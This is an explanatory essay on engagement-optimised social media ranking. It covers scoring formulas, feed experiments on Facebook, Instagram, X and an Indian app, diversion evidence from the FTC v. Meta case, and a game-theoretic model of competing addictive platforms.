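# Why engagement-optimised feeds are hard for one platform to abandon alone

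## How engagement ranking works and what giving it up would mean

Large social media and video platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X hold far more posts than anyone could look at, so software selects and orders a few for each user. Most of these companies order them by predicted engagement. Engagement means users' measurable activity on a platform: time spent, sessions started, clicks, likes, comments and shares. An engagement-optimised feed starts with the posts that a statistical model predicts will produce the most engagement. A chronological feed instead shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched to ranking by predicted engagement in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop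 with staff from seven platforms.

Critics blame engagement ranking for compulsive use, clickbait and hostile politics. A common reply is that no platform can stop alone, because its users would move to rivals that kept the ranking. If that is true, pressing a single company to reform achieves little, and the whole industry has to change together, by agreement or by law. If not, companies are using their competitors as an excuse to avoid changing.

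### From a thousand posts to one feed

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, by three Meta managers (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), describes how Facebook ranks posts. When someone opens the app, the system gathers the posts that friends, groups and pages have shared since that person's last login. It adds older posts that the person never reached, and posts that have since started a conversation among friends. A lightweight model cuts these candidates from more than a thousand to about 500, larger neural networks score each one, and the system sorts them by score. A last pass breaks up runs of the same kind of post, such as several videos in a row. X draws its candidates from the accounts a user follows and from a worldwide collection of posts, and ranks them all together.

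To score each candidate post, models use records of past behaviour to predict how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, summarises the method as asking how similar users engaged with similar posts. He estimates that a person who watches TikTok for an hour a day generates records on more than half a million videos in four years. Individual predictions are still poor. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok, but the method works well enough across millions of users.

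Companies also want revenue and users who are still content a year later, but nobody can trace those outcomes back to the choice of one post at one moment. Engagement can be measured for every post within seconds, which is why it became the working target.

A formula then turns the separate predictions into one number:

score = (weight of action 1 × predicted probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × predicted probability of action 2) + …

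The models estimate the probability of each response, but people at the company choose the weights, which can affect the ranking as much as the posts do. Suppose a user has three candidate posts, and the system predicts three responses to each: a like, a comment, and a "yes" if a survey asked whether the post was worth the user's time.

| Post | Like | Comment | "Worth my time" | Score with weights 1, 15, 0 | Score with weights 1, 2, 4 |
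|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's wedding photo | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 2.18 |
| Political quarrel | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| Bicycle repair guide | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 2.50 |

The first set of weights gives a comment fifteen times the weight of a like and gives the survey answer no weight. The quarrel scores (1 × 0.10) + (15 × 0.12) = 1.90 and ranks first, while the repair guide ranks last. The second set lowers the weight on comments and adds the survey answer, which reverses the order even though the posts and predictions are the same in both columns.

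Narayanan notes that Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like in 2018, then cut that figure to 1.5 in 2020 after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. X published its ranking code and weights in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of that code, counts about sixty predictions per post and gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that this particular viewer will take that action. It does not count actions already taken, so the many users who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes misread it. Reports are so rare that a small weight would never affect the order. The figures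 also date quickly, and by early December Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* put the weight of a like at 0.708.

### How attention becomes revenue

Most users pay nothing for these services. Advertisers pay to show ads between posts, so advertising revenue equals the number of ads shown times the average price of an ad. The longer users scroll, the more ads a platform can show them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and earns nearly all its money from advertising, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

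In the quarter before, Meta showed 14% more ads than a year earlier at prices 12% higher. Together, those increases compound to about 28%, which matches the rise in its total revenue. The number of people using its apps each day grew by only 3%, so most of the extra ads went to existing users. That requires either more time per person or more ads per minute. A company that loses a tenth of its users' time could therefore win back part of the money by showing more ads per minute, at some risk of driving users off. Lost time is a good guide to lost revenue, but the percentages may differ.

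### What a platform might give up

"Abandoning" engagement ranking can mean several quite different things, and people who argue about the cost often have different ones in mind.

The most drastic alternative to engagement ranking is a chronological feed for everyone. Several platforms have kept randomly chosen users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back, and that the gap lasted for months or years. Time spent also fell in a 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram. One reason is that there are more posts than users can keep up with. Instagram has said that by 2016, before it ranked the feed, its users were missing 70% of the posts in it. Chronological feeds can also contain more abusive posts. In Twitter's long-running chronological group,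 the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher than under the ranked feed, which also had quality filters.

A platform gives up much less by offering a chronological feed as an option, because few people take it. Between 1% and 10% of Twitter's users opted out of the ranked feed, according to research from 2022. The default setting strongly affects how many people use an option. When Meta let people hide the like counts on posts, 0.72% did, but when Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Few services now rely on chronological order alone, according to the R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, though X keeps a "Following" feed beside its main one.

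A platform can also keep the scoring system and change what goes into it, as the second set of weights did in the example. The new terms may be survey answers or quality signals, which are scores that don't depend on who is viewing the post, such as how informative or spammy it is. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about single posts, so this is not a big break from current practice. Since only a few users answer these surveys, the platforms train models to predict how the others would answer. The predictions are rough, and one company put their correlation with real answers at about 0.2.

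Quality signals can reduce engagement in the short term but increase it over time. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. There is less evidence that using surveys improves retention. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that a feed ordered by what users said they wanted contained less angry and partisan material but might strengthen echo chambers.

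Demotion is a narrower change, in which the platform still ranks by engagement but pushes down certain posts, such as sensational or borderline ones. YouTube did this to videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. It is hard to control how much demotion reduces a post's reach. In a simulation by Narayanan, making a viral post 10% less likely to be seen hardly changed its reach, but making it 20% less likely to be seen reduced its reach tenfold.

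Removing infinite scroll and autoplay doesn't change the ranking. Infinite scroll loads new posts for as long as the user keeps scrolling, and autoplay starts the next video automatically. Without them, the user reaches a stopping point and has to decide whether to continue. This shortens sessions, possibly by a lot, even if there is nothing wrong with the platform's ranking. A company could also switch to a chronological feed and keep infinite scroll.

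Whichever of these a company chooses, it may still base other decisions on engagement. Platforms judge most changes by an A/B test, which gives the change to a random group of users and compares them with the rest, usually for a week or two. They also set whole teams goals for daily users or posts viewed. If engineers take predicted clicks out of the formula but managers still approve only the versions that raise clicks, the feed will drift back towards favouring engagement.

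### Two terms from game theory

The claim that no platform can give up engagement ranking alone is based on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose a town has two shops, each deciding whether to open on Sundays. If both stay closed, each makes a weekly profit of 10. Opening costs a shop 2 in wages and brings no new spending into the town, but it takes 4 in profit from the other shop if that shop is closed.

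| | Shop B closes | Shop B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A closes** | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| **Shop A opens** | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

Shop A does better by opening, whether B is closed (12 against 10) or open (8 against 6). The same holds for B. So both open and each gets 8, when each would have got 10 if both had stayed closed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by not holding back, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if all had held back. It is named after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other. Both shops opening is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Such an equilibrium is stable but need not be good for anyone.

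The dilemma depends on whether the trade a shop takes from its rival, which economists call business stealing, is worth more than it costs to take. If Sunday opening drew away 1 instead of 4, a shop that opened alone would make 9, less than the 10 it made before, and both shops would stay closed without any agreement.

### The claim, link by link

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, gave the claim its best-known form in the late 2010s with the phrase "race to the bottom of the brain stem", for companies competing over attention through ever cruder appeals to instinct. Narayanan put the practical version in 2023: a large platform with rivals cannot realistically give its users a chronological feed and nothing else. The economists Ichihashi and Kim have built a formal model of such competition. Spelled out, the claim is a chain of five links:

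1. A platform that removes engagement-optimised ranking loses engagement.
2. Rival platforms gain what it loses.
3. That loss governs what companies decide to do.
4. Users would be better off if all the platforms changed together.
5. The companies cannot arrange a joint change themselves.

The links can fail separately, and each failure points to a different remedy. The loss of engagement seems well supported for a chronological feed but doubtful for quality signals, where the Facebook and YouTube results suggest that waiting may be enough to remedy it. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can raise engagement either by improving their work or by using tricks that users dislike. Once the creators have adapted to the ranking, a platform that ranks by engagement can end up with less engagement than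 one that ranks by quality. The quality benchmark is an ideal, since platforms often cannot observe quality directly. A short A/B test would still miss the effect, because creators do not change their work to suit a small test group.

Or suppose users do spend less time on the platform, but spend it on sleep and television instead of on rival platforms. Each company would then lose about as much under an industry-wide rule as it would by acting alone, so the argument for acting together would be much weaker.

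The comparison with the two shops is also imperfect, because players in a prisoner's dilemma themselves gain from holding back together, whereas the claim about platforms is that users would gain. If a joint change cut the total time people spend on all platforms, every company might earn less than it does now. The companies would then not be in a prisoner's dilemma, and they would fail to agree because none of them wants the result.

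## What a platform loses by switching off its ranking, and who gains

Experiments can test whether a platform loses engagement when it drops engagement-optimised ranking, and whether its rivals gain what it loses. Researchers have switched the ranking off for groups of users on Facebook, Instagram, X and an Indian video app. Plenty of evidence also shows what people do with the time they stop spending on an app, but most of it comes from people whom researchers paid or forced to stay off the app, or from outages.

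### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

In the best-known experiment, academics working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, and a control group kept the ranked feed. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the team invited people at the top of their feeds in August 2020 and enrolled adults living in the US who gave informed consent. Participants could let the researchers track their activity on other apps and sites.

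People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, compares both groups with the average American user. On Facebook, the control group spent 73% more time than that user and the chronological group 37% more, so the chronological group spent 21% less time than the control group (137 against 173, with the average user at 100). On Instagram the two figures were 107% and 84%, a reduction of 11%. One news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), put the chronological group's time at around half that of the control group. This seems to be a misreading of the Facebook comparison, in which only the time above the average roughly halved.

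The chronological feed also changed what people saw. On Facebook, political content rose by 15.2%, and content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from 2.6% of the average feed to a little over 4%. Hateful and intolerant posts fell by almost half, and people saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that untrustworthy content rose because Meta's ranking demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation, and a chronological feed does not. The experiment therefore removed these demotions along with Facebook's predictions of engagement, and the results don't show how much of the lost time was due to either one. The change in feed had no detectable effect on participants' political attitudes.

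Some of the lost time went to competitors. Fortune (2023) reported that people spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. According to other press reports, Instagram app users spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. These figures are weaker evidence than the fall in time, because they cover only participants who agreed to tracking outside Meta's platforms. They are also relative to the time people already spent on TikTok and YouTube. For someone who used TikTok for ten minutes a day, a 36% rise is less than four minutes, so the percentage alone does not show how much of Instagram's lost time went to TikTok.

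### Harsher and milder changes to the feed

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a much larger experiment in India, on a TikTok-like app with about 200 million users that the paper calls TipTop to hide its identity. The experiment went further than a chronological feed by showing randomly picked posts to 2 million randomly chosen users, while 6 million others kept the ordinary personalised ranking. Over a month, the average user with random posts spent 35% less time on the app but viewed only 14% fewer posts, which suggests that people also moved past each post faster. The app's terms of service covered consent, so the result does not depend on who volunteers for a study.

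Users who had seen the most "toxic" posts, meaning abusive ones aimed mainly at India's Muslim minority, cut back the most. In a follow-up survey of more than 8,000 people, they reported spending more time on other platforms. Kalra concludes that regulation has to cover several platforms at once. But a random feed is a severe test, because it ignores everything the app has learned about a user, which few reformers want, and doesn't even favour accounts the user follows.

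On X, switching off the ranking reduced engagement only slightly, if at all. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had already been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could measure a switch in either direction. Turning the ranking on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely users differ from each other). Turning it off lowered the index by 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.01. The index came from survey answers, which are a rougher measure than logged minutes. About one in seven participants said they had not mostly kept to their assigned feed, which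 would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

Removing a small part of the feed can also reduce the time people spend on a platform. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. The extension recorded what everyone saw for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid rude or hostile text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random part of the group, without notice. This removed about 7% of posts, comments and replies. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%. Time on 38 related websites, where the extension hid nothing, rose by 1.8 minutes a day, or 22%, and most of the increase went to other social media such as Reddit.

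Hostile posts seem to hold attention in their own right, so a platform that removes them loses some engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that interfering with a feed tuned for engagement would reduce engagement whatever was removed. They point to another experiment in the 2020 Meta project, which cut the posts that Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on time spent. In their own survey of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments.

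*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement* (2026) tested gentler alternatives to switching off ranking. Its browser extension collected the first 50 to 100 posts or comments that Facebook, X or Reddit was about to show and applied one of five alternative algorithms, which could also add new content. The platforms had already picked the candidates, so people still started from a personalised selection. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Anyone who found the new feed dull could remove the extension, so a study like this may miss some of the people a platform would lose.

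How much less time users spend on a platform therefore seems to depend on how much personalisation it removes. The experiments covered different platforms, years and kinds of user, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

### Paying people to leave

The most detailed evidence on who gains comes from a US competition lawsuit. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta, accusing it of illegally keeping a monopoly by buying two rising rivals, Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, in a market for "personal social networking". Meta replied that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. On 18 November 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), finding that TikTok and YouTube belonged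 in the market and that Meta held no monopoly in it.

The court put most weight on an experiment by the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (2026), by Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues including List, describes it in full. The researchers recruited about 6,000 Android users in the spring of 2023 and installed software that recorded the time spent on every app. For four weeks they paid half of them $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or, in a parallel experiment, from Instagram. The others received a fixed weekly sum. All the researchers worked for Meta in the case, and Meta stood to gain from results showing that its users had many alternatives.

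Payment reduced time on Facebook by 56 minutes a day in one experiment and time on Instagram by 35 minutes a day in the other, compared with the control group. The table shows where that time went, in minutes a day and as a share of the total reduction.

| Where the time went | Leaving Facebook (56.0 minutes) | Leaving Instagram (35.4 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's other app (Instagram or Facebook) | 2.8 (5.0%) | 4.7 (13.4%) |
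| YouTube | 4.7 (8.4%) | 6.7 (18.9%) |
| TikTok | 2.6 (4.7%) | 3.7 (10.5%) |
| Snapchat | 0.4 (0.7%) | 0.8 (2.2%) |
| Games | 8.1 (14.5%) | 1.0 (2.9%) |
| Web browser | 5.3 (9.5%) | 6.5 (18.3%) |
| All other apps | 10.0 (17.9%) | 1.6 (4.6%) |
| Off the phone | 22.0 (39.3%) | 10.3 (29.2%) |

The percentages are diversion ratios. A diversion ratio is the share of the time lost by one app that goes to a particular other app:

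diversion ratio = extra time on the receiving app ÷ time lost by the first app

YouTube picked up about 19% of the minutes that Instagram lost (6.7 ÷ 35.4). The standard error is 6 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 31%.

YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, Meta's large rivals for attention, together took about 14% of the time that left Facebook and 32% of the time that left Instagram. Another 13% of Instagram's loss went to Facebook, which Meta also owns. In both experiments, the largest single share went to time off the phone. That time was not necessarily spent offline, because the software recorded only phone use and would have missed YouTube on a television or Facebook's competitors on a laptop. Time that moved to the phone's browser could have gone to a newspaper or to Reddit.

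A big app will pick up some of the time people stop spending on another app simply because it is big. To allow for this, List divided each app's share of the diverted time by its share of people's earlier phone time. A result above 1 means the app gained more than its size would predict. When people left Facebook, Instagram scored 4, TikTok 2.7, YouTube 2.1 and Snapchat 1.9, and no other app scored much above 1. When people left Instagram, the scores for TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Snapchat were all between 2.1 and 2.7. Social and video apps are therefore unusually close substitutes, even though most of the diverted time went elsewhere.

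The argument that platforms must change together is stronger when these diversion ratios are higher. Suppose two equal companies each lose 10 minutes per user by adopting a milder feed alone, and 3 of those minutes go to the other company. If both adopt it, each loses 10 minutes but gets about 3 back, so its net loss is about 7 minutes, 30% less than if it had acted alone. With a diversion ratio of 14%, the combined share that went to Facebook's three outside rivals, the loss would be only 14% smaller. A rule for the whole industry would remove the gain to rivals but leave each company with most of its loss.

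Losing users' time may also cost a platform less money than it seems, because it can show more ads per minute. Since 2013 Meta has kept a random group of users who see no ads, and from that group Goodman and colleagues estimate that 10% more ads would cut time on Facebook by only 0.9% and on Instagram by 0.4%. A company that lost 20% of its users' time would need 25% more ads per minute to show as many as before. At Facebook's rate, those extra ads would reduce time by about another 2%. Revenue would recover less if advertisers paid less per ad in a more crowded feed. But revenue could also fall by more than time does, since people with the filtered Facebook feed in the toxic-post experiment saw 27% fewer ads a day while their time fell by only 9.2%.

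### When an app disappears

The court also had evidence from several natural experiments in which an app became unavailable. When Facebook and Instagram went down for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most use, followed by YouTube. Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok. During a 90-minute YouTube outage in 2018, time spent on Facebook rose by 7%.

TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, as a legal ban was about to take effect. Compared with the same hours on earlier weekends, Americans used Instagram 58% or 72% more, depending on the measure, and Facebook 10% or 12% more. Teenagers doubled their time on Instagram. The District Court gave this episode particular weight because it involved the apps in their current form.

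India's 2020 ban on TikTok lasted much longer than an outage. To estimate what would have happened without it, List built a "synthetic" India from other countries, weighted so that their combined Facebook and Instagram use tracked India's before the ban. Two weeks into the ban, Indians were spending over 20% more time on Facebook. After nine months the increase was over 60%, compared with no change in the synthetic India. Instagram use rose by 150% in the real India and by about 25% in the synthetic one, so the ban roughly doubled Instagram use. Afternoon-long outages probably understate how much people would switch if they had time to install other apps, follow new accounts and form new habits.

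These percentages show that the receiving apps gained a great deal, but not how much of TikTok's former audience did something else entirely. They are not diversion ratios, because the court's opinion does not give the amount of time TikTok lost.

*Drivers of Digital Attention* (Aridor, 2022), an experiment with no connection to Meta, found the same mixture of people switching to other apps and leaving screens. Aridor used parental-control software to block Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones for one or two weeks, and tracked their phones and computers for five weeks in all. Blocking Instagram raised time on other social apps by 22.7%. Blocking YouTube raised time on social apps by 15.1% but had no detectable effect on other entertainment apps. Both groups also shifted a large amount of time to off-screen activities. Because the study tracked computers as well as phones, it is better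 evidence of people leaving screens than the off-phone figure in the payment experiment. However, it had only a few hundred participants, most of them from university lab pools.

After Aridor blocked people from Instagram for two weeks, they used it about five minutes a day less, and a survey suggested that the reduction lasted at least another month. People who had lost YouTube kept using apps they had installed during the block. Aridor treats this as inertia, meaning that people use an app today partly because they used it yesterday. He then modelled how users choose between apps and calculated diversion ratios with and without inertia. Without it, less of the diverted time went to the most prominent apps and more went to smaller ones. Habit therefore explains part of what the big rivals gain when a competitor loses users, and people may not like those apps any better than the smaller ones.

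### From a missing app to a milder feed

These results can mislead because a platform that softens its ranking does not disappear. A person who cannot open Instagram has to do something else with the whole half-hour. A person with a duller Instagram still opens it, sees what friends have posted and perhaps closes it five minutes sooner. They might spend those five minutes washing up or sleeping, even if they would have spent the full half-hour on TikTok. The court acknowledged that bans and outages remove a product altogether, and that no evidence in the case measured what users would do if an app became slightly worse. The evidence as a whole pointed to strong competition, which was enough for an antitrust ruling.

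There is a theoretical reason to think the payment experiment's results also apply to a worse feed. In the model Goodman and colleagues use, a diversion ratio is the same whether using an app costs more money or means seeing more annoying ads, because both make each minute on the app less attractive. If a worse feed acts like a few more ads, the ratios in the table apply to it too.

But a change of ranking also removes a particular kind of material, which people may look for elsewhere. Someone paid to avoid Instagram has decided to cut down and may plan the time differently, whereas someone whose feed no longer offers amusing clips from strangers still wants the clips. In the payment experiment, people gave up 35 minutes of Instagram a day and their time on TikTok rose by 18%. In the 2020 experiment, a chronological feed reduced Instagram use by far less, yet time on TikTok rose by 36%, according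 to press reports. This is weak evidence, because the samples and years differ and many people were only beginning to use TikTok in 2020. But if people do go elsewhere for the missing clips, the diversion ratios from the payment experiment are too low for a change of feed, and the case for platforms acting together is stronger than those ratios suggest.

The feeds have also changed since 2020. Americans now spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at content from friends, according to the court's opinion. Most of their Instagram time goes to Reels, the short videos that Meta introduced in answer to TikTok, and these come entirely from accounts the viewer does not follow. A strictly chronological feed of followed accounts would drop them, so the loss today could be much larger than the 11% measured on Instagram in 2020. TikTok would presumably lose even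 more, since people spend over 70% of their time there in a feed that software chooses for them.

Another limitation of all the randomised experiments is that they changed the feed, or access to an app, for only a small number of people, so participants' friends kept posting and creators had no reason to change what they made. If a platform changed the feed for everyone, some friends would post less or leave, giving others a reason to leave too. For this reason, Aridor calls his estimates a lower bound on how much people would switch. Goodman and colleagues cite supporting work by Leonardo Bursztyn and others, which found that people's valuations of alternative apps rise more when TikTok disappears for everyone than when they alone give it up.

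Creators might respond to a platform-wide change by relying less on clickbait, as in the model by Immorlica and colleagues, and that could push the result in the other direction. Even the Indian experiment could not detect such a response, because it gave random posts to only 1% of the app's users.

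## A model in which the platform that holds back loses attention

Experiments show how users react when a feed changes, but not what a company would choose if it expected that reaction, or how its rivals would respond. Economists study those questions with formal models. They specify who chooses what, in which order and for what reward, and then look for a Nash equilibrium. The model that comes closest to the claim about engagement ranking is in *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), a Bank of Canada working paper that *Management Science* published in 2023. In the model, competing platforms make their services worse to take users' time from each other, and a platform that refuses gets less of that time.

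### Who chooses what

The model has several platforms and one user, who represents users in general. Each platform first decides how addictive to make its service, without knowing what the others will decide. The user sees these decisions, chooses which platforms to join, and then divides time among them. Joining costs no money, and the user can join any number of platforms. Each platform tries to maximise the attention it gets from the user, because its advertising revenue grows with attention.

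In this model, addictiveness, written d, is a design choice that makes a platform less worth joining but makes each further minute on it more attractive. Possible examples are intrusive notifications, infinite scroll, and news feeds full of low-quality posts that people are likely to watch. An engagement-optimised feed fits the definition only if it has both effects. The model assumes these effects, so it is not evidence that any real feed has them.

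The user's payoff is the benefit from each platform they join, minus the cost of the time they spend:

payoff = u(a₁, d₁) + u(a₂, d₂) + … − C(a₁ + a₂ + …)

Here a₁ is the attention the user gives to platform 1, d₁ is that platform's addictiveness, and u is the benefit the user gets from it. C is the cost of total attention, which covers mental effort and what else the user could have done with the time, such as work. Total attention cannot exceed A, a limit that might come from the number of hours in a day or from a law that restricts use.

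One of the formulas that Ichihashi and Kim offer for the benefit is

u(a, d) = 1 − e^−(a − d)

where e is about 2.718. Each extra minute adds a little less than the one before. Someone who spends 0.5 units of attention on a platform with zero addictiveness gets a benefit of 0.393, and a little more time there would add benefit at a rate of 0.607 per unit. If addictiveness rises to 0.168, the same half unit brings a benefit of only 0.282, but the rate for further time goes up to 0.718.

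A user who could have only one of these two platforms would choose the less addictive one, but a user who has joined both will spend more time on the more addictive one, because the next minute there is worth more. The formula also leaves a user slightly worse off for joining an addictive platform and never using it, since u is then below zero. In practice, that could reflect the effort of signing up or the privacy lost by handing over personal data.

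### Why a worse service could hold people for longer

A service can become less valuable and more absorbing at once, which the paper explains mainly by habit. The user first decides whether to join, then uses the platform for a while before any habit has formed. Afterwards they judge each session against what they have become used to, so they need more time on the platform to get the same satisfaction. The more addictive the platform, the more extra time they need. In the model, a far-sighted "long-run self" decides whether to join, and a series of short-sighted selves decide how long to spend on the platform, so the person who joins can foresee the habit but cannot control it later.

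The Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy group, summarises an experiment in which self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for an estimated 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This is some evidence for the model's assumption that people spend longer on these apps than they would like. The model also assumes that people foresee this when they decide whether to join, which the experiment does not show. The model does not fit people who join a platform and use it carefully enough to avoid forming a habit.

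A second explanation does not depend on habit. Suppose a platform requires personal data at registration and uses it to personalise what it shows. If people dislike giving up the data more than they value the personalisation, the requirement makes the platform less attractive to join. But once they have handed over the data, the personalised service gives them more reason to stay on the platform than a generic one would.

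Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) use a similar assumption in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*. They argue that an ad-funded platform can profit from showing content that harms its users, if that content makes further time on the platform more appealing. They warn against treating a rise in engagement as a sign that users are better off.

### Two platforms and a fixed amount of time

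A small example with two platforms shows how competition raises addictiveness. The user has one unit of attention to give (A = 1) and loses nothing by giving it (C = 0), so they always give all of it. The benefit from each platform follows the formula above.

The user's last decision comes first in the calculation, because the platforms base their own choices on it. A user who has joined both platforms moves time towards whichever offers more for the next minute, until the two are equal. With this formula, that happens when a₁ − d₁ = a₂ − d₂. Since the two amounts of attention must add up to 1,

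a₁ = 0.5 + (d₁ − d₂) ÷ 2

If the platforms are equally addictive, each gets half of the user's attention. A platform that is 0.1 more addictive than its rival gets an extra 0.05, all of it from the rival.

Each platform therefore has a reason to go higher, as long as the user still joins. Suppose both set addictiveness at 0.1. The user gets 0.659 from using both and 0.593 from giving all their time to one, so they join both, and either platform could raise its level a little without losing them. If both set it at 0.25, using both brings 0.442 and using one brings 0.528, so the user drops one of them. The stable point is where the two options are worth the same:

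2 × (1 − e^−(0.5 − d)) = 1 − e^−(1 − d)

The solution is d ≈ 0.168, at which the user gets 0.565 from using both platforms and would get the same from using either one alone.

When both platforms choose 0.168, each gets 0.5 of the user's attention, the same as if both had chosen zero. But the user is worse off, getting 0.565 instead of 0.787.

Yet neither platform can stop alone without losing attention. If one drops to zero while the other stays at 0.168, the formula gives the first 0.416 of the user's attention and the second 0.584. The platform that stopped loses about a sixth of its audience's time, even though its service is now better and the user's payoff rises to 0.681.

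The rival would probably not stay at 0.168, either. Because the user is now better off on the reformed platform, the rival can raise its addictiveness to about 0.24 before the user finds it not worth joining. The reformed platform's share then falls to 0.38, and the user's payoff falls back to 0.632. The user is still better off than when both platforms were addictive, but gains less than a third of what they would if both dropped to zero.

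Ichihashi and Kim prove the general version of this result for two or more platforms (their Proposition 2). In the only equilibrium, all the platforms choose the same level of addictiveness, which is always above zero. It is the level at which the user is indifferent between joining every platform and leaving one out. Zero cannot be an equilibrium because the user would then strictly prefer to join every platform, so any one of them could become slightly more addictive, keep the user and take some time from the others.

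The numbers have no empirical meaning, because addictiveness has no natural unit and a different formula would give a different loss. But the example shows that a company can lose attention by improving its service, even when its users know exactly what they are getting.

### When competition leaves the user worse off

But competition also forces each platform to stay good enough to be worth joining, because a user with several to choose from loses little by refusing one. In this model, whether competition makes services better or worse overall depends largely on how scarce attention is.

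If the user has so little time that a single unaddictive platform would fill all of it, a monopolist gains nothing from addictiveness because it already has all of the user's time. Two competing platforms in the same position will still use addictiveness to compete for shares of that time, as in the example above. The user in that example would have been better off with one platform with zero addictiveness, which would have given them 0.632, than with the two addictive platforms, which gave them 0.565.

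If the user has plenty of time, a monopolist does gain from addictiveness, because it increases total use. The monopolist will raise addictiveness until joining is barely worthwhile for the user. A competitor limits how far it can go. These two results make up Proposition 3, which does not cover what happens in between.

The paper plots an example that uses the same benefit formula but subtracts 0.5 from the user's benefit for each unit of attention. Solving it for three limits gives the figures below.

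| Attention limit | Addictiveness with one platform | Addictiveness with two | User's payoff with one | User's payoff with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.143 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.163 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0 | 0 |

The user does better under monopoly when the limit is 0.5 and with two platforms when it is 1, with the change at about 0.81. When the limit is 2, the user has enough time for both services, so the platforms stop competing for that time and each behaves like a monopolist.

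Comparing one platform with two mixes the effect of rivalry with the benefit of having a second service. Proposition 4 avoids this by keeping the number of platforms fixed and comparing competition with a case where the platforms choose their addictiveness jointly to maximise their combined profit. Joint choice lowers addictiveness and leaves the user better off when attention is scarce enough, but competition is at least as good for the user when attention is plentiful enough. Adding platforms has much the same effect as shortening the user's day, because more services share the same time. For any limit on attention, a large enough number of competing platforms will leave the user worse off than joint choice would, provided that the first moments on each unaddictive service are valuable enough.

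The scarce-attention case has a weak point. A monopolist that already has all of the user's time earns the same at zero addictiveness as at a somewhat higher level, so profit doesn't determine which level it chooses. Ichihashi and Kim assume that it chooses the one that is best for the user. If it chose the equally profitable level that was worst for the user, competition would help even a very busy user. The assumption is unnecessary if addictive features cost something to build, because a monopolist would then not pay for features that bring it no extra attention.

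### When every platform would earn more under a limit

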